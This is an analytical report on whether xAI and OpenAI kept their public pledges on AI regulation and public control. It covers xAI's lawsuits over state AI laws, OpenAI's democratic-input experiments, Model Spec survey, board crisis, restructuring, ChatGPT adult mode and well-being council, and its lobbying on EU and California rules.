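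Going to court does not by itself contradict a call for regulation. Legislatures sometimes pass unconstitutional laws, and a company that sues leaves the decision with a judge. Musk could also say that he wanted rules against disasters, and that neither a list of datasets nor a duty to prevent discrimination would stop one. But xAI's argument in Colorado is harder to reconcile with his call for regulation. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), the company claimed that an AI model is itself protected expression. If the courts agreed, states would find it harder to defend many other laws on AI models, possibly including one like the bill Musk endorsed in 2024.

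The Minnesota case is the hardest to reconcile with his earlier statements. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Campaigners estimated from a sample that there were at least 23,000 sexual images of children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Minnesota then banned tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect.

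A federal judge twice refused to block Minnesota's law against "nudified" images, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. He did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeal court put the law on hold while the case continues. xAI says Grok now has "rigorous protections" against such images and has begun suing users who get around them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026).

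xAI may well have a point about the drafting. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has no sympathy for the company, thinks the law has real problems and reaches well beyond the apps it was meant to stop. But Musk had said that governments should regulate AI like any other technology that could harm the public, and should do so before the harm happened. Minnesota acted after the harm had happened, on his own company's product. If xAI objects only to the wording, it could propose a narrower ban and support it.

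The EU's own ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission is investigating Grok under its law on online platforms. Musk's company X is asking a European court to annul a €120 million fine under the same law for, among other things, selling blue "verified" badges that could mislead users. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government is supporting the challenge. But X also gave the Commission a plan for complying with the rules, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

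## OpenAI: public input on its models and a board able to dismiss its chief

On 22 May 2023, six months after Musk's first polls on Twitter, OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left, published *Governance of superintelligence*. In it, Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people everywhere should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". A bound is something a model must not do for anybody, and a default is what it does unless the user asks for something else. They said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, but planned to experiment.

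They were also unclear about who would decide. They wanted an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems, but thought individual countries should define what an AI is allowed to say. Within the bounds, they wanted each user to have a lot of control. A global electorate, a national regulator and an individual user would set very different limits, and OpenAI did not explain whose would apply.

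At an event in San Francisco around the same time, Brockman said OpenAI was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. Wikipedia's editors can settle many disputes by checking a published source, but people deciding whether a chatbot should offer emotional support can't settle the question that way.

### Ten experiments in democracy

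Three days after the statement, OpenAI's nonprofit parent offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and test a democratic process for setting AI's rules. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines such a process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by October. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when an AI assistant should give medical advice, but cared more about the methods than the answers. It said the results were not meant to bind it, "at least for now".

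According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of its staff and outside experts chose the ten winners. Two of the winners approached the task very differently.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, set out to write rules that Americans of all parties could accept. Their process has five steps:

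1. Between 250 and 300 people, chosen to match the US population, learn about an issue, answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Nobody can read hundreds of answers, so software estimates how each person would have voted on the ones they didn't see.
2. The team picks the answers with the broadest support, and the AI model GPT-4 turns them into draft rules.
3. Experts point out mistakes and gaps, and the team revises the draft.
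4. A second group, about as large as the first, reviews the new draft, and the team revises it again.
5. Another 1,000 people vote on the final version.

The second step scores each answer by its support in the group that likes it least. If 90 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree with an answer, it scores 40 and ranks below an answer that 60 per cent of each party agree with.

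The team ran the process three times. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The final rules won 75 per cent support on medical advice, 78 per cent on vaccines and 81 per cent on wars and conflicts, with at least 70 per cent in every demographic group the team checked. One vaccine rule was that an AI assistant should trust medical journals over drug companies when the two disagree.

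These numbers are a little less impressive than they look, because the method discards answers that divide people. As Konya and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't help when there is no consensus but somebody still has to decide. The organisers also made many important choices themselves, including which experts to consult, and found those experts through their own contacts.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to learn what people care about beyond their slogans. They recruited 500 Americans, who each picked one of three questions, such as what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked them what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Someone might begin with a political slogan and end by wanting to help the girl find an older person to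 talk to. The chatbot wrote this up as a "values card", which the participant could edit.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The team ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, which gives a value more weight if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose towards the top as more people took part, although nobody had told the participants to treat those women as experts.

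About 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position. But the team had instructed GPT-4 to make each change in the stories look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been responding to how convincing the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result, and this is a weakness in a method meant to let people govern models.

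Several of the ten teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. These are reasons not to bind a company forever with a single vote, but they don't rule out binding votes altogether, since elections have similar problems and countries deal with them by voting again.

### The survey on the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. That May it published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Spec contains rules that users cannot override and defaults that they can. OpenAI wrote these itself and invited comments, although they are almost exactly the "bounds and defaults" that people around the world were supposed to decide.

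By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described its main survey, of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All participants could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

Each participant read between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking, but did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

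The 80 per cent figure is not the share of people who approve of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 may have favoured popular replies regardless of the Spec, because its earlier training had included data on human preferences. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a higher or lower figure.

OpenAI's researchers, with help from an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to the company's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the outcome of three of them:

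| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Clarified that models may write it about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it is not manipulative in exploiting the traits of a person or group |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Agreed with the aim but put it off until it had better safeguards |

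OpenAI later took advice on erotica from a council of outside experts on well-being, but it made all three of these decisions itself.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the tailored political content. Participants had compared replies to one request at a time, and nobody had asked them to consider a campaign sending millions of different messages to voters. But they could have considered that risk if OpenAI had explained it and given them time to discuss it, as Konya and colleagues did with vaccines. OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process includes deliberation and a final decision by the participants. The survey had neither, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final changes.

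OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. It also says public feedback has led to many changes. But in its report on the survey, OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules, so the public can influence the defaults more easily than the bounds.

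A follow-up in January 2026 produced better information but gave the public no more power. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. Survey participants wrote many of the criteria. For example, people wanted a reply on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. In a test with 982 people, participants preferred replies that scored higher on the criteria to lower-scoring ones a little over 60 per cent of the time. Outsiders can use the data to check how far OpenAI's models depart from what these people wanted, but OpenAI doesn't have to change its models to match.

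All this is consultation, or level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. OpenAI kept its promise to experiment. Its leaders' larger pledge that people should decide the bounds and defaults counts as bypassed, because OpenAI wrote the Spec and has approved every change to it. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had paid for ten prototypes of a mechanism for public decisions, and at least one could produce a complete set of rules for $10,000. This weakens the defense that its leaders had admitted that year to having no mechanism.

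### "The board can fire me"

Altman also said he was answerable to his own board, which had binding power. "The board can fire me; I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as adding that the board needed, over time, "to be democratised to include all of humanity". In that remark he gave no date or procedure for the change.

OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom. They ran a nonprofit that controlled a business, and they answered to no shareholders. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no seat on the board. Altman held no shares, and Robison (2023) reports that he said he already had "enough money". He also didn't want stock market investors to influence OpenAI's decisions. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t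 go public now*, quotes his warning that a company with superintelligence might do things "that public market investors would view very strangely".

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

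| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. |
| 18–19 November | The directors discussed a return with Altman, then appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, instead. |
| 20 November | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever signed the letter too. |
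| 21–22 November | OpenAI announced Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. |

The board was able to fire Altman. At Davos two months later, he recalled his remark and said, "The board did that," according to Fortune (2024). But the directors could not make the dismissal last, and three of the four who had voted for it lost their seats.

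The directors were partly to blame. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples to the employees they were asking to accept his removal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. The directors also seem to have had doubts before most of the staff threatened to leave. According to Quartz, Altman said he was invited back almost immediately, and was angriest when the directors announced Shear's appointment instead.

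Many employees supported Altman because they admired him or feared that the company would collapse. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, because nearly all of them could move to a company that already had the computers they needed. The board legally controlled OpenAI, but the company might soon have lost nearly all its staff.

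It is harder to judge whether the directors were right to dismiss him. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, rather than concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The new directors weren't neutral, because they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, but the findings may still be right.

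OpenAI kept the pledge in part. The board could dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had far more influence over whether he stayed dismissed. His lack of shares mattered little because his power came from people who would follow him to another company.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders that must also pursue a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would own shares in it. Investors wanted ordinary shares in place of the existing ones, which capped their profits. One investor, the Japanese company SoftBank, could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not finish the change by the end of 2025.

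OpenAI needed the consent of two officials whom it had not chosen. State attorneys general enforce the law on charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let the revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025. Their main conditions were:

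- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards, and can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own standards.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to be in the same position.
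- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes to how OpenAI is governed.

The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but controls the company through its right to appoint directors.

These conditions limited OpenAI's management more than the grants and the survey did, because the attorneys general could have gone to court. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control and had to give up that part of its plan, though it had not pledged to let the attorneys general decide.

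The company's directors still have the formal power to dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace them if they refuse. But when the change took effect, every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee. The Foundation's directors were therefore mostly overseeing themselves. They also all knew what had happened to the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

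The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because its stake could lose value if the safety committee stopped a profitable model. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, and the Foundation intends to spend the money on causes such as curing diseases. Kolter's position reduces this conflict, since he has no duties to the company's shareholders, but the committee's other members could sit on both boards.

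The restructuring also gave OpenAI a chance to act on Altman's wish for a board that included all of humanity. OpenAI could have reserved a seat for somebody chosen by lot, or let outside organisations nominate a director. Instead, the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. Altman pledged to do this "over time" and set no deadline, so the pledge isn't broken, but OpenAI made no progress on it in the restructuring.

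### "Not just made by AI labs"

In April 2026, Altman returned to the idea of public control in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which put "democratization" first among five principles for OpenAI's work. He wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs".

This is weaker than the 2023 statement, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said people should decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems. This time Altman did not specify which decisions are key, and "not just" would let the labs keep a share in all of them. He also did not describe a process. Under another principle, he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say who would decide that such a period had begun. He did promise to be transparent about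 when, how and why the principles change, which will make it easier to notice if this one is dropped.

In August OpenAI launched a blog for its new Strategic Futures team, which studies how free societies can prevent AI from concentrating power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that no single company or small group of companies should control the basic structure of society. He also sees a danger in giving everyone unlimited access to powerful AI, so he wants a balance of power like the one the American founders designed. Ball speaks only for himself, and he proposes principles for research rather than a way for the public to make decisions.

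Altman made his remark about people deeply controlling the future three days later, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports that he worried people who fear losing control of AI would give up too much liberty for safety, and so leave a few companies in charge.

None of these statements gives anyone outside OpenAI a vote on what its models do. The April principle is too vague to test, but OpenAI could start small by choosing one disputed default in the Model Spec, running Konya and colleagues' process on it, and promising beforehand to adopt the result unless it publishes a veto with reasons. That would move OpenAI from level 1 to level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale and would cost about a tenth as much as one of its 2023 grants.

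## OpenAI: the well-being council and sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI spent nearly two years considering whether ChatGPT should write erotica for adults. In May 2024, the company wrote in its first Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the Spec, told NPR that OpenAI wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights (Michigan Public, 2024). The people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 also favoured erotica for consenting adults.

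In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that he had discussed methods with ChatGPT. About a week later OpenAI said it had begun assembling a council of specialists in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but the company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

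### Three statements in two days

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI named the council's eight members. They included David Mohr, a professor who studies how technology can treat depression and anxiety, and David Bickham, who researches how social media affects young people. OpenAI repeated in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He had not warned his staff about the announcement.

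OpenAI said it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But Altman had already publicly announced the product and when it would be released.

The critics included the investor Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied on 15 October that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He wrote that society sets boundaries for things like R-rated films, and that OpenAI wanted "to do a similar thing here". Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut* quotes most of the post.

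Altman was deferring to adult users, who would decide for themselves what to read, and to existing social norms about what children may see, rather than to the experts. A company can consistently ask psychologists whether a product is harmful and still think it should not be the one to decide whether the product is immoral. Altman also kept some decisions for OpenAI, which would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

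The comparison with films is weaker than it sounds. In the United States, the film industry's own trade association rates films, and children under 17 can see an R-rated film with a parent. Raters watch the finished film, but nobody could rate ChatGPT's sexual content in advance because it would write something new for each user. OpenAI would have to write the rules, check users' ages and judge its own output.

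California's legislature had also just passed a bill to keep minors away from chatbots that would foreseeably have sexually explicit conversations with them or encourage them to harm themselves. The technology industry lobbied heavily against it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it as too broad the day before Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica, according to O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*.

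### The case for letting adults choose

Adults in most democracies may legally read and write erotic fiction, and nobody expects a word processor to block it. Written erotica needs no performers, so making it exploits nobody. Asking for it in private exposes nobody else to it. Altman promised that users "won't get it unless you ask for it", according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025).

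A ban is also a moral decision. When OpenAI refuses to write a sex scene, it applies one standard to hundreds of millions of people, including romance novelists and couples who want something to read together. They did not elect the company either. If a small number of users are vulnerable, it seems better to find and help them than to treat every adult as vulnerable.

Altman (2025) had set out the general principle a month earlier in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI's internal phrase for it was "Treat our adult users like adults", which meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. As a more difficult example than erotica, he said that ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a character commits suicide. ChatGPT would not give teenagers that help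 or flirt with them, because OpenAI put their safety ahead of their freedom.

This is a good argument for allowing erotic stories, but a weaker one for a chatbot that plays the user's lover, because the chatbot might affect the user's ability to decide when to stop. Amanda Askell, who works on ethical questions at Anthropic, complained that people often confuse the two. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* reports that she was more worried about romantic relationships with AI, which could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". Altman's announcement combined erotic content and companionship, since the new version of ChatGPT would also "act like a friend" to anyone who wanted one.

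OpenAI also stood to make money from giving adults this freedom. About 29 million people were already using chatbots made for romantic or sexual bonding, according to research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University that O'Brien cites. In an August podcast, Altman was asked to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. After a long pause, he said OpenAI hadn't "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet". He didn't quite contradict himself two months later, because text on request is not an avatar. He also said the friendlier ChatGPT was not meant to maximise usage. But that same month the head of ChatGPT told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

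### The council says no

OpenAI missed its December date. In January 2026 it briefed the council on the feature, by then called "adult mode", and every member opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the story. The members thought that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get it. One warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", mentioning users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

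The company had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. It therefore bypassed them, by the test used for the other pledges. It had reserved the right to do so from the beginning and had promised only to ask them a question, but it made poor use of the eight experts by consulting them after it had made up its mind.

Some evidence supported the advisers' concern about dependence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse, because lonely people may use it more. The study was also not about erotica. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 per cent of users, about 1.2 million people at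 the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

The concern about minors was easier to check. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and the Journal reported that at one point the system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have asked for erotica, but the justification for the feature depended on only adults being able to get it.

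OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company could have lowered the error rate by requiring stronger evidence before treating anyone as an adult. More adults would then have had to show identification, which Altman had called a worthwhile privacy compromise. He had also promised that the system would assume a user was under 18 if there was doubt, and a 12 per cent error rate suggests that it was not yet cautious enough.

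Some employees shared the council's concerns. They worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and people giving up real relationships. TechRadar reports that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. The company says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false".

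The public knows about the council's opposition only from the Journal's reporting. Unlike Meta with its Oversight Board, OpenAI had not promised to respond publicly to its council's recommendations, so it could reject unanimous advice without giving a reason.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. It still intended to release the feature. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," it told the Journal, in a statement quoted by Futurism.

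On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The reports describe several reasons, and the council is known to have raised only some of them:

| Reported reason | Did the council raise it in January? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment, because there was too little "empirical evidence" | Yes, it warned about emotional dependence |
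| The age system still made errors in more than 10 per cent of cases | Yes, it warned that minors would get access |
| Some staff doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| Some investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside" | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| Models trained on sexual material also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was hard to filter out | Not as far as anyone has reported |
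| OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding assistants and other core products, and drop "side quests" | Not as far as anyone has reported |

OpenAI itself gave the first and last reasons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports the employees' doubts about the mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports the investors' remark and the details of the training problem, and suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

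Investors had good reason to be nervous. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The scandal over Grok's fake nude images was also recent. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, that week too, so its cuts were not limited to sexual content.

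The council's members got the outcome they wanted, but the evidence does not show that their advice caused it. When they objected in January, OpenAI carried on. It changed course two months later, after investors had objected, engineers had run into problems and management had decided to concentrate on other products. Any of these might have led to the change without the council's advice.

The advice may still have helped. OpenAI's official reason for waiting closely resembles the council's first objection, and employees who opposed the feature could cite eight experts who agreed with them. The Journal's story also put the words "sexy suicide coach" into the news shortly before OpenAI gave up on the feature, which is unlikely to have reassured investors. If the council influenced the decision through that story, its influence depended on a leak, and OpenAI's next advisers may not be able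 to count on one.

Adult users did not get to decide either. Altman had said in October that OpenAI would help people "without being paternalistic", but in March the company withheld a legal product from adults, partly because it did not know whether the product would be good for them. That may well have been the right decision, but Altman had said that decisions of this kind were not OpenAI's to make, so his pledge to adult users counts as bypassed.

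### Adult mode and the council since then

OpenAI had not brought the feature back by September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The company describes the project as "on hold", according to Business Today (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on sexual content. Elgan (2026) writes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version also stops the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. He takes the launch as proof that OpenAI can remove harmful features and chooses to leave them in for adults. Altman would presumably answer that adults are entitled to them. But the teen version may not be reliable enough to support a separate service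 for adults. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it in October and found that its safeguards did not work as promised.

The council has had more visible influence on how OpenAI builds its safety features. Before OpenAI launched parental controls in 2025, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of the messages. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working with the council on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the adult may need support. By June, OpenAI listed only six members on the page where it had introduced eight, and did not explain there why two had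 gone.

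## OpenAI: calls for regulation and political spending

OpenAI promised its well-being council very little, but in May 2023 Altman had asked senators to create an agency that could keep OpenAI's models off the market. No such agency exists, so the best evidence of what he meant is how OpenAI lobbied on the bills lawmakers did write, along with its president's personal political spending.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

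Much of what Altman told the senators committed him to nothing. He said, for example, that OpenAI wanted "to work with the government" to stop the technology going wrong, according to CTech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*. He became specific when Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would make, and he named three:

1. A new agency would license the most capable AI systems.
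2. The government would set safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would audit models against those standards.

The licence was the most demanding of the three, because an agency could refuse to grant one. Some critics suspected that the company favoured licensing because start-ups would find a licence harder to get than OpenAI would. Altman answered that the rules should apply to the leading companies and not to small ones.

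### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

A month later TIME magazine published documents in which OpenAI asked for lighter rules in Europe. TIME had obtained them from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, which put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and rely instead on a requirement to label such content.

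OpenAI got both changes. The final Act, which the EU passed in 2024, gives general-purpose models their own category and does not make them high-risk by default. It requires labels on some AI-made content, such as deepfakes. But it also adds duties that were not in the 2022 draft. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents to the authorities.

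The documents embarrassed OpenAI, but they don't show that Altman went back on what he told the Senate. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before he testified, and a company can want strict rules for the most capable models and still object to rules for the model it sells to schools and shops. The final Act's duties for the most powerful models are fairly close to the standards he described to Kennedy. European lawmakers made the decision, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

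### SB 1047, the bill that came closest

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the California bill that Musk later endorsed. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few models had reached, if any. It dealt with "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. In its final form the bill required a developer to:

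- write a safety plan before training the model, publish an edited version and follow it;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

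The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules if someone had suffered harm or there was an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

SB 1047 included the audits Altman had proposed to Kennedy but not the licence, and it left most of the standards to the companies. OpenAI still opposed it. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should regulate the most advanced models, because their risks concern national security and different rules in each state would be hard to follow. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

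Kwon's case for federal rules was reasonable. The people who know most about biological weapons work for the federal government, and Altman had already asked for a federal agency. The warning about an exodus was much weaker because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever it had its offices. Wiener also noted that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, but Anthropic had sent him a list of amendments and then cautiously supported the revised bill.

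OpenAI had endorsed a federal bill that would have made the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, but the institute's standards would have been voluntary. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. That is a little unfair, since Altman had asked for a federal law. But no binding federal bill was close to passing, and Kwon must have known that stopping SB 1047 would probably leave the decision with the companies for at least another year.

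Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. A Newsom spokesperson told Politico that no single interest group determines the governor's decisions on AI.

### A lighter touch

In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, OpenAI instead urged the federal government to stop states from regulating AI. Its 15-page submission to the White House complained of hundreds of state bills and proposed that companies get relief from them in return for voluntarily working with a federal institute. Because the proposal included no binding federal standard to replace state rules, OpenAI was asking to make the decisions itself.

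Altman returned to the Senate that May. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, but a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say that he still wanted a milder form. He said he would like a single federal framework with a "light touch".

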